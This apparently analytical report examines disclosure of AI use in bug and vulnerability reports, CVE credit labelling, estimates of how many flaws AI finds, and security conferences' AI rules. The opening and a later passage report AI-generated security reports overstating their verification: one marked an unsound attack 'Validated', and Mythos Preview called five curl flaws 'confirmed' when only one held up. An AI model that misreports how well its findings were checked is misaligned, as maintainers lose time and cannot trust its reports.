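A report can disclose AI use truthfully and still exaggerate how thoroughly its findings were checked. Liu and colleagues reproduce a report that Browser-use, a project for letting AI agents operate web browsers, received in January 2026. The report named the product that generated it, Argus Security, and the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it described an attack scenario as "Validated". The attack required someone to control a web address, but that address was a constant in the project's code. A project member replied that the findings were not accurate. The reporter had fully disclosed the AI use, and the disclosure also advertised the product.

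Companies mostly seek publicity in their own blog posts, and the public record may differ from those posts, as with AISLE's OpenSSL finding. Readers can therefore see AI given too much credit for finding a flaw in one place and too little credit for the same flaw in another.

### AI use in 120,918 bug reports

The study by Liu and colleagues has the best evidence on what happens to reports once AI's role is visible. They randomly chose 100 popular GitHub projects from 376 that met their criteria, and added the Linux kernel. They used language models to sort the reports, included the reporters' later comments in the input, and required the models to extract supporting text wherever a label needed explicit evidence.

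The researchers classified reports as AI-discovered, AI-assisted, or suspected, the last for reports that a maintainer thought were AI-generated but that had not been confirmed as such. They put all other reports in a group called "Other", where AI involvement was "absent or unknown". Any report whose writer used AI without leaving a trace is therefore in "Other", so the total of 3,000 AI-involved reports (2,508 AI-assisted, 396 AI-discovered and 96 suspected) is a minimum.

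The share of reports involving AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 1.9% in 2025, then reached 11.1% in September 2026, compared with 8.3% for that quarter as a whole. AI-discovered reports grew fastest, from 23 in 2025 to 372 in the first nine months of 2026. The rise extended beyond a few projects, as the five most active projects' share of AI-involved reports fell from 71.2% to 22.3%.

Part of the rise could still come from greater openness. The visible share is the true share multiplied by the fraction of AI users who leave a trace. The visible share grew about twelvefold, so if that fraction doubled over the period, the true share grew only about sixfold.

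Visible AI use was a poor guide to whether a reported bug was real. Among reports with a clear verdict, maintainers confirmed 61.0% of the AI-involved ones and 51.3% of the others. But AI-involved reports were spread unevenly, with Python projects receiving 47.5% of them and only 23.8% of all reports. When Liu and colleagues compared reports to the same project in the same quarter, the confirmation rate for AI-involved reports was 0.37 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

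The kind of help mattered more. The researchers fitted a statistical model to 68,773 reports with clear verdicts, adjusting for the project, the quarter, AI's role, how the bug was found and how complete the report was. The odds ratios below compare reports with each kind of AI help to otherwise similar reports without it. A value of 2 means the odds of a "valid" verdict were twice as high.

| What AI helped with | Valid share of reports with a clear verdict | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
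|---|---|---|
| Reproduction and testing | 81.2% | 2.25 (1.16 to 4.38) |
| Diagnosis | 65.9% | 1.42 (1.07 to 1.87) |
| Recommending a fix | 64.6% | 1.36 (1.02 to 1.82) |
| Writing the report | 63.9% | 1.05 (0.78 to 1.41) |
| Finding related information | 56.8% | 0.93 (0.72 to 1.20) |
| Debugging support | 51.0% | 0.66 (0.39 to 1.12) |

After a correction for the number of tests, only reproduction and diagnosis have a statistically significant association with validity, though recommending a fix narrowly misses significance. The result for writing may leave out some of AI's benefit, because complete reports were more likely to be valid and the model already accounts for completeness. If AI helps a reporter remember the version number and the expected behaviour, that benefit appears under completeness.

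The association between reproduction and the verdict may also be due as much to the bug being real as to the reproducer's influence, since a model can build a working reproducer much more easily for a real bug than for an imaginary one.

Maintainers nevertheless rejected explicitly AI-generated reproducers more often than others (23.53% compared with 5.14%). The sample included only 34 AI-generated reproducers, so the higher rate represents eight rejections. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain (odds ratio 8.16, interval 3.15 to 18.86). Maintainers also used 13 of the 34, a slightly higher share than for other reproducers, though that difference could be due to chance.

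Dislike of AI alone probably does not explain the rejections, since the researchers counted a rejection only when a maintainer identified a specific error or gave a technical reason. Still, maintainers may search harder for errors in something they know a model wrote. The comparison group also includes reproducers from people who used AI without disclosing it, and nobody knows how many there are or how well they worked.

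Even in reports of bugs they confirmed, maintainers rejected or corrected about a third of the technical claims and a third of the proposed fixes. Reporters therefore have a reason to say which parts came from a model, even when they are sure the bug exists.

### Extra attention for some reports, silence for others

Liu and colleagues also counted what maintainers did in the first 30 days after a report arrived, such as asking for information, reproducing the bug, investigating the code or proposing a fix. They left out the Linux kernel because they could not reliably tell who was a maintainer there. Reports in the "Other" group received 2.00 actions on average. Compared with other reports to the same project in the same quarter, AI-assisted reports received 0.46 more actions each and AI-discovered reports 0.93 fewer.

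About half of the extra work on AI-assisted reports was validation. Maintainers also made one extra request for information per ten reports. Liu and colleagues suggest that these reports are complete enough for maintainers to start investigating straight away, but maintainers then have to ask which details the reporter observed and which are unverified model output. If they are right, a reporter could save the maintainer a question by explaining this at the start.

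The 0.46 extra actions may help or hurt the reporter, depending on what the reporter wanted. Someone who hoped for a quick fix might welcome a maintainer who tests the reproducer and reads the code. However, the share of these reports closed within 90 days was 3.27 percentage points lower than for comparable reports.

Maintainers replied to fewer than one in five AI-discovered reports within 30 days. Of the 160 reports closed within 90 days, 96 had no clear verdict, and 71 of those 96 had no follow-up comments.

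Liu and colleagues attribute this to how the bugs were found. About half of the AI-discovered bugs came from reading source code, whereas 70% of the AI-assisted ones came from ordinary use of the software. Someone who runs into a bug while working can answer questions about it and will complain if nothing happens. A suspicious line of code may not have affected any such user, so maintainers have little incentive to start working on it.

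That explanation is plausible, but the study does not test it against the alternatives. Maintainers might avoid reports that say an AI found the bug. They might also fix some bugs without comment, since a developer can close a GitHub issue by merging a fix that refers to it. The researchers took their verdicts from maintainers' replies, so a report that led to a fix but got no reply could look as if it had been ignored.

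Comparing reports within the same project and quarter removes differences between projects and periods, but not between reporters. People who mention AI may be more conscientious than those who hide it, or less experienced and unaware that mentioning it could count against them. The study therefore cannot show what would have happened to the same report if it hadn't mentioned AI. A project could find out by asking every reporter about AI use and hiding the answer from a random half of its triagers.

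The researchers' own submissions show that disclosing AI use doesn't necessarily get a good report rejected. They sent maintainers 53 reports of bugs that AI had discovered through fuzzing, and disclosed both the AI involvement and the human checks. When the study came out, maintainers had confirmed 37 and rejected 2, and most of the rest had no clear verdict. In the main sample, maintainers had confirmed only 25.5% of AI-discovered reports. But the 53 reports also had minimised reproducers and had gone through internal review, so disclosure probably explains little of the difference.

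### Evidence from code contributions

More researchers have studied disclosure of AI use in code contributions than in vulnerability reports. The two practices are related, but a pull request is normally public from the start, has no embargo and rarely earns a bounty. Projects may also want to know about AI use in code for copyright reasons that hardly apply to a bug report.

Li, Chase and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, searched the public records of 11 quantum computing projects and 8 mainstream scientific Python projects. In the median quantum project, 0.43% of pull requests from the first nine months of 2026 included a disclosure of AI use, compared with 4.56% in the median mainstream project. The researchers removed repeated template text before searching so that a template's question about AI would not count as a disclosure.

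All eight mainstream projects ask about AI in their pull request template, but only three of the eleven quantum projects do. Asking may explain part of the gap in disclosure rates, though the projects differ in many other ways, and the rates varied more within each group than between the two. One person can also determine a project's rate. In one project, half of the commits (recorded code changes) made in 2026 disclosed AI use, and a single maintainer wrote 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

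Li and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds, and there are signs that the true rates are much higher. In a separate survey of the quantum software community, 715 of the 917 people who answered a question on AI use (78%) said they used it for quantum tasks. This is a share of people, while the other figures are shares of pull requests, so they can't be combined into a compliance rate. Still, it would be surprising if that community used AI for fewer than one pull request in 200.

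Developers can also disclose AI use in commit messages. Kraishan (2025), in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, analysed 14,300 commits from 2023 to 2025 and reported that 95.2% mentioned AI. That figure is almost no guide to how common AI use is, because he found the commits by searching GitHub for the names of AI tools and phrases such as "AI generated".

Only 29.5% explicitly credited an AI tool with the work. Another 64.8% mentioned a tool without crediting it. Many of those may be commits that add support for GitHub's Copilot or fix a bug in it, and their authors would have had nothing to disclose, so 29.5% is not a disclosure rate.

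Among commits that mentioned Claude, 80.5% credited it explicitly, compared with 9.0% for Copilot. Kraishan thinks the users of each tool have developed their own norms, but software defaults are a simpler explanation. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) points out that some coding agents put a signature in the commit message, while many leave no marker. Explicit credit in Kraishan's sample also rose from 6.0% in July 2025 to 58.9% in September, and a change in a popular tool's settings could cause such a quick rise more easily than a change in norms.

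Some projects tell coding agents to leave the signature out, so a missing signature may mean only that the contributor followed the rules. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of the files in which projects give agents instructions, reports that among projects with rules for commit messages, 7.4% prohibit crediting the AI and 3.5% require it. For pull request descriptions, 5.7% require disclosure and 1.9% prohibit it.

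Kraishan found that disclosure had a modest effect. He compared two groups of pull requests: 311 that explicitly credited AI and 2,897 that only mentioned a tool. Those that credited AI drew an average of 3.68 comments, against 3.05 for the others, and 38.4% of their comments contained a question, against 31.2%. Formal reviews did not differ significantly, and the tone of the comments was close to neutral in both groups.

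These differences are small, and curiosity would explain them just as well as suspicion would. They also don't directly measure what people lose by disclosing AI use, because the comparison group is not made up of people who used AI and hid it.

### No direct count in security reports

No published study appears to have measured how often people who report vulnerabilities truthfully say whether they used AI when asked. Such a study would need a way to tell who used AI without relying on the reporters' own answers, and most security reports are private while they matter.

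The nearest thing to direct evidence is Stenberg's impression, in April 2026, that people reporting vulnerabilities to curl "rarely mention exactly which AI tool or model they used". Nearly every report showed signs of AI at the time. He gave no count, and added that the team didn't really care. curl had never asked for the model's name, so reporters who left it out were not evading its question.

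The answers to that question would be better evidence. Anyone with access could compare them with the team's judgement of each report, although that judgement would also be a guess.

The 96 "suspected" reports in Liu and colleagues' sample may include some from people who concealed their AI use. Of the suspected reports with a clear verdict, maintainers confirmed 38.6%, compared with 61.2% of AI-assisted reports. Maintainers are more likely to voice a suspicion when a report is bad, and some of these reporters may not have used AI at all, so the gap doesn't establish that people who hide AI use send worse reports.

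AI companies could supply firmer evidence, since they know which flaws their models found. Someone could take a company's list of findings and count how many of the original reports and advisories mention a model. Some would not, even for companies that want the publicity, as the OpenSSL advisory shows, and the count would be weak evidence of how often individuals disclose.

### Making a truthful answer easier

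A project that wants more honest answers about AI use can reduce the drawbacks of disclosing it, make hiding it riskier, or rely less on reporters for the information.

The wording of the question is the easiest thing to change. When curl asked about AI use, it promised extra scrutiny only to reporters who said yes. A more neutral version would ask every reporter what first pointed to the flaw and what a person had checked, so that mentioning a model did not lead to a longer form. This is sensible, but nobody seems to have tested whether it makes answers in vulnerability reports more truthful.

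The layout of the form can also help maintainers tell evidence from speculation, even if the reporter doesn't say where the speculation came from. Liu and colleagues recommend that reporters describe the failure they observed before giving any AI-generated diagnosis or fix, and put the proposed cause in a separate section.

A promise not to penalise reporters who truthfully say they used AI goes further, provided that the project can keep it. Deno's rule for code contributions comes close to such a promise. Projects that forbid AI in reports cannot make one. The Linux kernel's developers cannot fully make one either, because a reporter who discloses AI use loses the embargo, even though nobody intends that as a punishment.

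Rules also change quickly. Hora and colleagues found that 51% of 92 dedicated AI policy files had been revised at least once, in some cases to improve the rules on disclosure. A project that punishes undisclosed AI use should check which version of its policy the reporter could have read.

Punishing concealment has fairly wide support. Afroz and colleagues surveyed 229 open-source practitioners, and 63% said they were likely to require disclosure and treat undisclosed AI use as a violation. Slightly more, 73%, were likely to tighten automated quality checks, which don't depend on contributors' honesty.

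Penalties can only be fair if the method of catching people is reliable, and detection is weak. One of the maintainers interviewed said that "LLMs are very poor at detecting other LLMs". Even a fairly good detector would lead to many false accusations. Suppose it flags 90% of AI-written reports and 5% of the rest, and that 83 of 1,000 reports are AI-written. It would flag about 75 reports correctly and 46 wrongly, so 38% of the flagged reports would not be AI-written.

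Detecting AI-written text also doesn't show how a flaw was found. Even a perfect detector would have classified Carlini's FreeBSD report as human-written, because he wrote the email himself.

Logs could supply some of the information that reporters now have to remember and admit. Many harnesses could record the model's name and version, the files it read, the commands it ran and the results of its tests. Liu and colleagues recommend that maintainers' investigation bots keep much the same record, so that other maintainers can verify and reuse the findings. A reporter's software could condense its log into two or three lines for the report and keep the full version in case the maintainer asks for it.

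Logs can also be incomplete. A reporter can edit a log or send only the session that looks best, and a log from one tool would not show that the idea came from another. Researchers may have good reasons not to share a full log, which can contain trade secrets or unfixed flaws in someone else's software. An individual who asked a chatbot a few questions in a browser may have only a chat history and would still have to decide whether to mention it.

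## What labels would add to the measurement of AI capability

Researchers estimating how many flaws AI systems find have to work from the public record, which contains only what finders disclosed and CNAs then published. They have counted the credits that mention AI, looked for AI's effect in the growth of CVE records, and compared companies that had an advanced model with companies that didn't. These methods give very different results, and consistent labels would help with only some of the gaps.

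### Counting the records that mention AI

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could search their own and open-source software for flaws. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of flaws. VulnCheck searched every CVE record for the word "Anthropic" to see how many of them had become public, and found 75 matching records. Of these, 35 described flaws in Anthropic's own tools or in products connected to them, and 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or partners. VulnCheck could tie only one record, for a flaw in FreeBSD, to Project Glasswing.

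That single record is a poor measure of what Mythos Preview could do. Of the 40 records, the 28 for Firefox date from February and March, before the launch. Anthropic was also keeping most of its newer findings secret until fixes were ready.

Even the 40 may not all be AI discoveries. Thirty-eight of the credits mention Claude, but the other two give only a person's employer. One of those two is Alex Gaynor's credit for the OpenSSL flaw, which he may have found without AI. VulnCheck's summary also attributes ten records to Calif's project, but its list credits Calif on nine. Such errors are easy to make because the credits are free text that someone has to read.

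Counts also depend heavily on which cases they include. In May, *The Mythos Hype Index* (Kjoelen, 2026) reported that fewer than 200 CVEs credited AI-assisted discovery. Yet *SoK* (Lbath, Suri et al., 2026), a November survey of what language models can do in vulnerability research, counted 268 for 2025 alone. It included a CVE if the record's credit, or a list from an AI lab or vendor, named a system based on a language model or the system's operator. Those lists can include cases that the CVE record leaves out, which may explain much of the difference.

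By this rule, the number of records naming an AI system rose to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026. But the total number of CVE records also rose, from 39,638 between January and October 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Records naming an AI system were only 2.4% to 2.8% of the total in each quarter. Lbath and colleagues call their count a lower bound because most records name no tool.

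The share of records crediting AI stayed flat while the monthly total nearly quadrupled between January and October. If AI caused most of that growth, the share should have risen. Either AI was not the main cause, or most of the new AI discoveries went into records that don't mention AI.

A count can also mix up finding flaws with fixing them. *Agents on the Patch Path* covers 469 GitHub advisories that link to code changes publicly crediting an AI coding agent, compared with 13,199 other advisories from the same months. In the 469, the agent usually worked on the fix, and a person may have found the flaw. Someone who searched advisories and their links for the names of AI tools could easily count these cases as AI discoveries.

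### More than half of records have no credits

Many CVE records could not show an AI credit even if the finder had fully disclosed using AI. Syed took a census of 4,889 published CVE records from 148 CNAs and found credits in 2,294 (46.9%). Of the 37 CNAs with at least 20 records, 16 never included credits, 13 included them at least 95% of the time, and 8 were in between.

| CNA | Records in the census | Records with credits |
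|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 570 | 0 |
| VulnCheck | 473 | 434 |
| Microsoft | 438 | 0 |
| Linux | 416 | 0 |
| WPScan | 342 | 342 |
| VulDB | 291 | 290 |
| Red Hat | 143 | 82 |
| Apache | 96 | 60 |
| MITRE | 86 | 0 |

GitHub, Microsoft and Linux published 29% of the records in the census. Lbath and colleagues attribute two thirds of the increase in CVE records in 2026 to six CNAs, including these three. Credits are therefore missing from many of the records behind that increase.

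Syed's paper calls the census a two-week window but dates it from 1 June to 14 August 2026, which is almost eleven weeks. The first two weeks of August seem more likely, because Syed started with 5,037 identifiers and the NVD listed 9,919 new records in July alone, according to a chart by Dror Poleg. The 438 Microsoft records also fit a single monthly release, since Brinqa (2026), a security company, quotes other firms' counts of around 400 for August.

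The mistake probably makes little difference to the overall result. Lbath and colleagues found that 43% of 2026 records name a finder, and *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports 43.4% for January 2024 to October 2026. Figures for individual CNAs are less reliable. All 18 Apache records in Syed's pilot study had credits, but only 62% of Apache records in the census did.

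The NVD's copy drops all credits, so anyone counting AI credits there would get zero however many flaws AI had found. NIST had finished analysing 14 of the 43 records that Syed traced there, so its backlog doesn't explain the loss.

### Looking for AI in the growth of CVE records

Because there are so few credits to count, several analysts have counted records instead. In May 2026, Garrity compared CVE counts with the same part of 2025 and found increases of 563% for Chrome, 476% for GitHub and 157% for Mozilla. He considers this consistent with wider use of AI, but says that not every increase can be attributed to it. GitHub's figures are the most persuasive, because Garrity quotes Madison Ficorilli as saying that no reporter accounted for more than about 3% of the volume and no project for more than about 7%. One would expect such a widespread increase if many people had started using a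 new kind of tool at about the same time.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted only high- and critical-severity flaws reported by 21 large organisations, to avoid noisy submissions from less reputable sources. The June 2026 count was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Poleg found a similar jump for 20 vendors, from 433 high-severity records in July 2025 to 2,363 in July 2026. Epoch AI thinks easier discovery is "almost certainly" part of the reason, but that more people may also have looked for bugs.

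Ben Edwards was more cautious at the CVE Program's July forum, pointing out that a person still has to review and publish each finding, so more discoveries don't directly produce more CVE records. A CNA with too few staff may publish at a steady rate while its backlog grows, and one that automates its work may suddenly publish far more without any change in how people find flaws.

*Looking for the AI vulnerability flood*, an analysis from Edwards's company, Empirical Security, examines each of the 100 most prolific CNAs separately and criticises people who pick a set of CNAs, add up their records and declare an AI spike. Only 24 of the 100 had measurably accelerated in the previous 18 months. Growth across the whole catalogue had already sped up in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out.

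Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) offers another explanation. By the end of April, CVE publications were 46% above the forecast he used, and he attributed almost all of the excess to two organisations that had greatly increased their output. But the size of the excess depends on the forecast. Gamblin's was 43,757 records for the year, while the earlier forecast by FIRST, an international association of security teams, was 59,427, according to the *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (June 2026)* from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (2026). If that higher figure were spread evenly over the year, publications in the first four months would be almost exactly on forecast.

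Later data make it harder to attribute the growth to a few organisations. By October, Lbath and colleagues found increases in every class of vulnerability and at about two thirds of the largest CNAs. Records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold, after growing no more than 1.3-fold in any year from 2019 to 2025. Records from third parties, such as bug bounty programmes, rose 1.6-fold. Lbath and colleagues suggest that code owners have gained the most from AI discovery so far.

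If they are right, this could also explain why the share of records crediting AI stayed flat. A company that finds a flaw in its own product has little reason to credit anyone, whether an employee or a model. The growth in CVE records is good evidence that something large changed in 2026, and AI is the most plausible cause. But the growth doesn't show what share of the new flaws AI found, because different mixtures of better tools, more searching and faster publication could produce the same curve.

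### Comparing firms with and without Mythos Preview

Mosk's study, from November 2026, is the most careful attempt to isolate the effect of one model, and its main estimate doesn't depend on credits. It compares 13 Glasswing firms, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic bars from using its models. The data cover October 2025 to September 2026, six months either side of the launch. The central equation is

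log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + *β* × access

where *N* is the number of vulnerabilities in a firm's products that became public in a given month. The firm effect removes lasting differences, such as Microsoft always having more published flaws than a small router maker. The month effect removes changes that affect every firm in the same proportion. The remaining term, *β*, measures how much the Glasswing firms' disclosures grew relative to those of the Chinese firms once they had access.

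Mosk estimates *β* at 0.784, an increase of about 120%, or roughly 36 more disclosures per firm each month than the earlier average of 29. Repeating the test with an imaginary launch one year earlier showed no effect. The average Glasswing firm's own staff also found more flaws, rising from about 4 a month to 32. Mosk considers this the most direct evidence that the model led to new discoveries, although internal finds account for only about a third of the total increase.

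The result depends a good deal on the comparison group. The Chinese firms are mostly much smaller, and Chinese law restricts how they disclose flaws. When Mosk compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large non-Chinese firms instead, the estimate fell to 0.339, which corresponds to an increase of about 40%, and the evidence that it differs from zero was weaker. That comparison had to end in May because some of the 26 firms may have gained access to the model in June. The effect was also smaller in the first two months of the comparison with Chinese firms, so the short window may explain some of the difference between the two estimates.

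Mosk measures what access to Mythos Preview added, because the firms without it had other AI tools. Neither estimate is therefore AI's share of discoveries. Access also came with usage credits, of which Anthropic had committed up to $100 million, and firms that had joined a well-publicised programme may have searched harder even without the model.

The study also counts only published flaws. Its estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, but Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month, most of them still unpublished. The model may therefore have increased the number of flaws found by much more than the number published so far.

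#### How Mosk identified the finders

Mosk needed to know who had found each flaw so that he could separate the firms' own discoveries from those of outside researchers. The CVE credits name a finder for only 43.4% of records, so he combined them with 27 other sources, including vendors' acknowledgement pages, bug bounty reports, GitHub's advisories and the notes attached to code changes. He split each credit into separate names, removed intermediaries such as bounty platforms, and merged entries where one person appeared under both a real name and a GitHub account.

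This identified at least one finder for 73.0% of the CVEs. Mosk kept the other 47,630 in the study as "unknown". He counted a flaw as an internal find only if a source gave explicit evidence of it, so the true number of internal finds is probably higher than his count, both before and after the launch. He classed researchers as outsiders if the organisation they were most often credited with was not a Glasswing firm.

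He then followed 7,237 outsiders who had received credit for a flaw published in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than researchers who had never worked on it. They also reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. Mosk acknowledges that part of the fall may continue an earlier decline. It could also be partly an artefact if vendors with many more flaws to publish became less careful about crediting outsiders.

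Mosk's work shows that missing names can often be recovered, but it reveals very little about how people found the flaws. His database lists 41,299 finders, of whom 39,597 are people and only 14 are AI systems. A researcher who used Claude for nearly all the work is usually listed as a person. Matching names can't reveal the method if neither the vendor nor the researcher recorded it.

### The arithmetic of incomplete labels

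A label for AI-discovered flaws would record the method directly, but only where people used it. Let *p* be the true share of recorded flaws that AI found, *c* the share of records that can carry a label, and *d* the share of AI discoveries that finders disclose. Suppose that nobody falsely claims to have used AI, and that AI found the same share of flaws in records with and without labels. The share of records that carry an AI label is then

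observed share = *c* × *p* × *d*

Syed's 46.9% is a reasonable value for *c*, since CNAs that omit credits today would probably omit a new optional label too. If AI found 40% of all flaws and finders disclosed its use in half of those cases, the observed share would be 0.469 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 9.4%. Counting only the labeled flaws would miss more than three quarters of those AI found.

It would also be difficult to interpret a change. If the observed share doubled in a year, any of the following could be the reason:

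| What changed | *c* | *p* | *d* | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 46.9% | 40% | 50% | 9.4% |
| AI found twice the share of flaws | 46.9% | 80% | 50% | 18.8% |
| All AI users disclosed it | 46.9% | 40% | 100% | 18.8% |
| Twice as many records carried labels | 93.8% | 40% | 50% | 18.8% |

The current counts can't show whether AI finds a small minority of flaws or most of them, because nobody has measured *d* for vulnerability reports. The 2,290 records that Lbath and colleagues found are about 2.6% of the total for those months. If 43% of records can carry a credit, the same formula puts *p* × *d* at about 5.9%. AI would then have found about 12% of all flaws if half of its users disclosed using it, but about 59% if only one in ten did. These figures are approximate, partly because Lbath and colleagues also used lists from outside the CVE records.

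The assumption that AI finds the same share of flaws everywhere is probably wrong as well. WPScan, which covers add-ons for the website software WordPress, fills in credits on every record, while the Linux developers never do. If AI finds a larger share of flaws in operating systems than in WordPress add-ons, even honest labels would understate its overall share, and they would overstate it if the opposite is true.

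### What an explicit "none" would add

If the only label is "AI", a blank could mean that a person found the flaw, that the finder concealed AI use, or that the CNA never asked. Adding a "none" label would let readers rule out some of these cases. The new label would have to describe how the flaw was found, unlike the "none" in GCVE's existing standard, which describes the vulnerability information.

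In a hypothetical set of 1,000 records with the same values as before, 469 can be labeled. AI found the flaws in about 188 of those. Half of the finders who used AI disclose it, so 94 records are labeled "AI" and another 94 are left blank. The remaining 281 involved no AI, and are all assumed to be labeled "none". The other 531 records cannot be labeled.

A reader can now be sure that AI found at least 94 of the 1,000 flaws (9.4%). It found at most 719 (71.9%), because 281 records are labeled "none". Without the "none" labels, the upper limit would be 100%.

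This is still a very wide range, mainly because of the 531 records from CNAs that don't use labels. Persuading a few large CNAs to add them would narrow it more than making every finder honest:

| Situation | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, with "none" labels | 9.4% | 71.9% |
| All AI users disclose it | 18.8% | 71.9% |
| GitHub, Microsoft and Linux also add labels | 15.2% | 54.4% |

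The calculation assumes that people who conceal AI use leave the label blank. If they all chose "none" instead, the upper limit would fall to 62.5%, and these false labels would make the data look more precise. Among the labelled records alone, AI's share would appear to be 20%, half its true value. An option such as "declined to answer" would help with measurement too, because it gives people who don't want to disclose AI use an alternative to lying.

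Researchers could also estimate the missing part by taking a random sample of unlabelled records and asking the finders, in confidence, whether AI had first identified the flaw. With 400 truthful answers, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. People who ignored the survey might differ from those who replied. But a confidential answer has fewer consequences for the finder than a public label, and no CNA would have to change its software.

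### Why labels cannot give a success rate

If every CVE record had a complete and truthful label, researchers could compare AI-discovered flaws with others much more reliably. Lbath and colleagues compared the few records that name an AI system with other records from the same CNAs and found that both groups were rated high or critical about as often. In 2026, Chrome's developers took a median of 16 to 26 days to fix the flaws in reports that named an AI system, compared with 36 to 45 days for external reports in general. With better labels, researchers could check whether these results also hold for the many unlabeled AI discoveries.

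But CVE records contain only successes. If one model finds ten flaws after searching 20 programs, and another finds ten after searching 2,000 similar programs, the first is far more capable at this task, but both leave ten records with the same label.

Wrong reports are also missing from the record. Garrity recounts that Stenberg's team accepted only one of the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview reported in curl. Even a perfectly labelled CVE catalogue would include only that one and omit the four rejected claims.

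Adding the rejected reports would give a model's precision, the share of its reports that are correct. Lbath and colleagues use precision as their main measure because nobody knows how many flaws a system has missed in real software. To measure the share of flaws a model catches, researchers need a set of flaws they already know about.

Benchmarks provide this kind of denominator. In one that Mosk cites, with 898 real vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 (about 17%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 120 (about 13%). However, these success rates are for writing exploits, and only for flaws that the researchers had chosen. Labels would show what people find with AI in ordinary use, which a benchmark can't measure.

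The number of published records also depends on what happens after a flaw is discovered. By October 2026, developers had fixed 82 of the 87 flaws that Google's Big Sleep agent had reported, according to Lbath and colleagues. As of June 2025, recipients had fixed the flaws in 130 of XBOW's 1,060 reports on HackerOne. Yet the bounty programmes had judged 72% of XBOW's 886 closed reports to be genuine, so the low number of fixes reflects how recipients handled the reports more than XBOW's ability to find flaws. Since CVE records are usually published with a fix, counting them would favour systems whose reports get quick attention.

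To measure capability, researchers would need at least the following as well:

| Information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version | One product name can cover models of very different ability |
| Harness | The same model can perform much better with better tools and instructions |
| Cost | Finding ten flaws for $100 is a different achievement from finding ten for $100,000 |
| Targets searched | The number of attempts is needed to calculate a success rate |
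| Failures | Rejected reports and fruitless searches show how reliable the model is |
| Human hours | People may have done much of the work before or after the search |

The model version can make a large difference. On ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1, but a credit to "Claude" alone could refer to either. Cost also affects who can search for flaws. Ken Williams of Broadcom told the CVE Program's forum that not everyone has equal access to the money and infrastructure needed for frontier models. Labelled flaws could therefore increase because an existing model became cheaper, not because a new one was better.

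Lbath and colleagues' scale describes the human contribution to discovery more directly than GCVE's or picoclaw's. It runs from A0, where the AI contributes nothing, to A5, where it chooses its own targets and works across many of them for long periods. At A3 a person still prepares each target or helps when the AI gets stuck, and at A4 the AI completes the task on a given target without help. Having a person check the results afterwards doesn't lower the level. The FreeBSD discovery would be A4 based on Anthropic's account, in which people chose FreeBSD and the model did the rest of the search.

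To find out when AI systems reached each level, Lbath and colleagues collected more than 50,000 sources with the help of AI agents and reviewed 128 dated steps by hand. CVE records that named the model and its level of autonomy would have made some of this work unnecessary.

Most of the missing information describes a whole search campaign rather than a single flaw. A CVE record has no sensible place for the 1,990 programs in which a model found nothing. Lbath and colleagues recommend that records name the tool and that finders publish the number of targets and reports behind their results. A company could publish one summary of a campaign and link to it from each record. Anthropic's public list of findings already includes some of the totals.

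Even a full account of a campaign would not show uplift, because people might have found some of the flaws without AI. Sunkavally thought he could have found the ActiveMQ flaw by hand in about a week. Measuring uplift requires a comparison such as Mosk's, and labels would make that comparison more convincing. If most of the Glasswing firms' extra disclosures named Mythos Preview, it would be harder to argue that the firms had simply put more people to work. If few did, something other than the model might explain Mosk's estimate.

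## Disclosure and reproducibility in security research papers

Unlike a CVE record, a research paper has room to report the cost of a search and the programs in which a model found nothing. The four leading security conferences, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), USENIX Security, NDSS and ACM CCS, all now have rules on generative AI. These rules tend to merge the duty to state that AI helped write the paper with the duty to state how AI produced the result.

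Disclosing AI assistance matters for reproducibility only when the AI helped produce the result. If a researcher runs an AI agent on forty image libraries but writes the whole paper without AI, others still need to know the agent's model and instructions to repeat the search.

### What the four conferences ask authors to disclose

The rules below are for the 2027 conferences, except those for CCS, which are from 2026. Desk rejection means the organisers reject a paper without sending it to reviewers.

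| Conference | What authors must disclose | Where | Exempt | Stated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE S&P | AI use in the research method or the writing, with reasons | A field on the submission form | No stated exemption | Desk rejection, and possibly a ban of more than a year for all authors |
| USENIX Security | Nothing, but authors answer for all AI-generated content | Not applicable | Not applicable | Desk rejection or other sanctions for fabricated content |
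| ACM CCS | All AI use | Acknowledgements for light editing, a separate section for substantial text, code or data | Nothing | For fabricated content, desk rejection, a report to the authors' institutions, bans or retraction |
| NDSS | AI-generated content, in proportion to its amount | A footnote or citation and the acknowledgements for a few sentences, more detail for whole sections | Help with spelling, grammar and clarity | None specific to AI disclosure |

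Only IEEE S&P's organisers explicitly ask about AI in the research method. ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* covers part of the method by requiring authors to name the tools that generated code, data or descriptions of experiments and to explain how they checked the output. NDSS's rule is about preparing the paper, so the researcher with the forty libraries would have nothing to disclose under it.

That gap matters more when AI played a small part in the research than when the agent is the subject of the paper, because reviewers would expect a paper about an agent to describe it anyway. A researcher studying router flaws might ask a model which thirty functions to inspect, do the rest by hand, and never mention the model. Other researchers who tried to repeat the study would not know how those functions were chosen.

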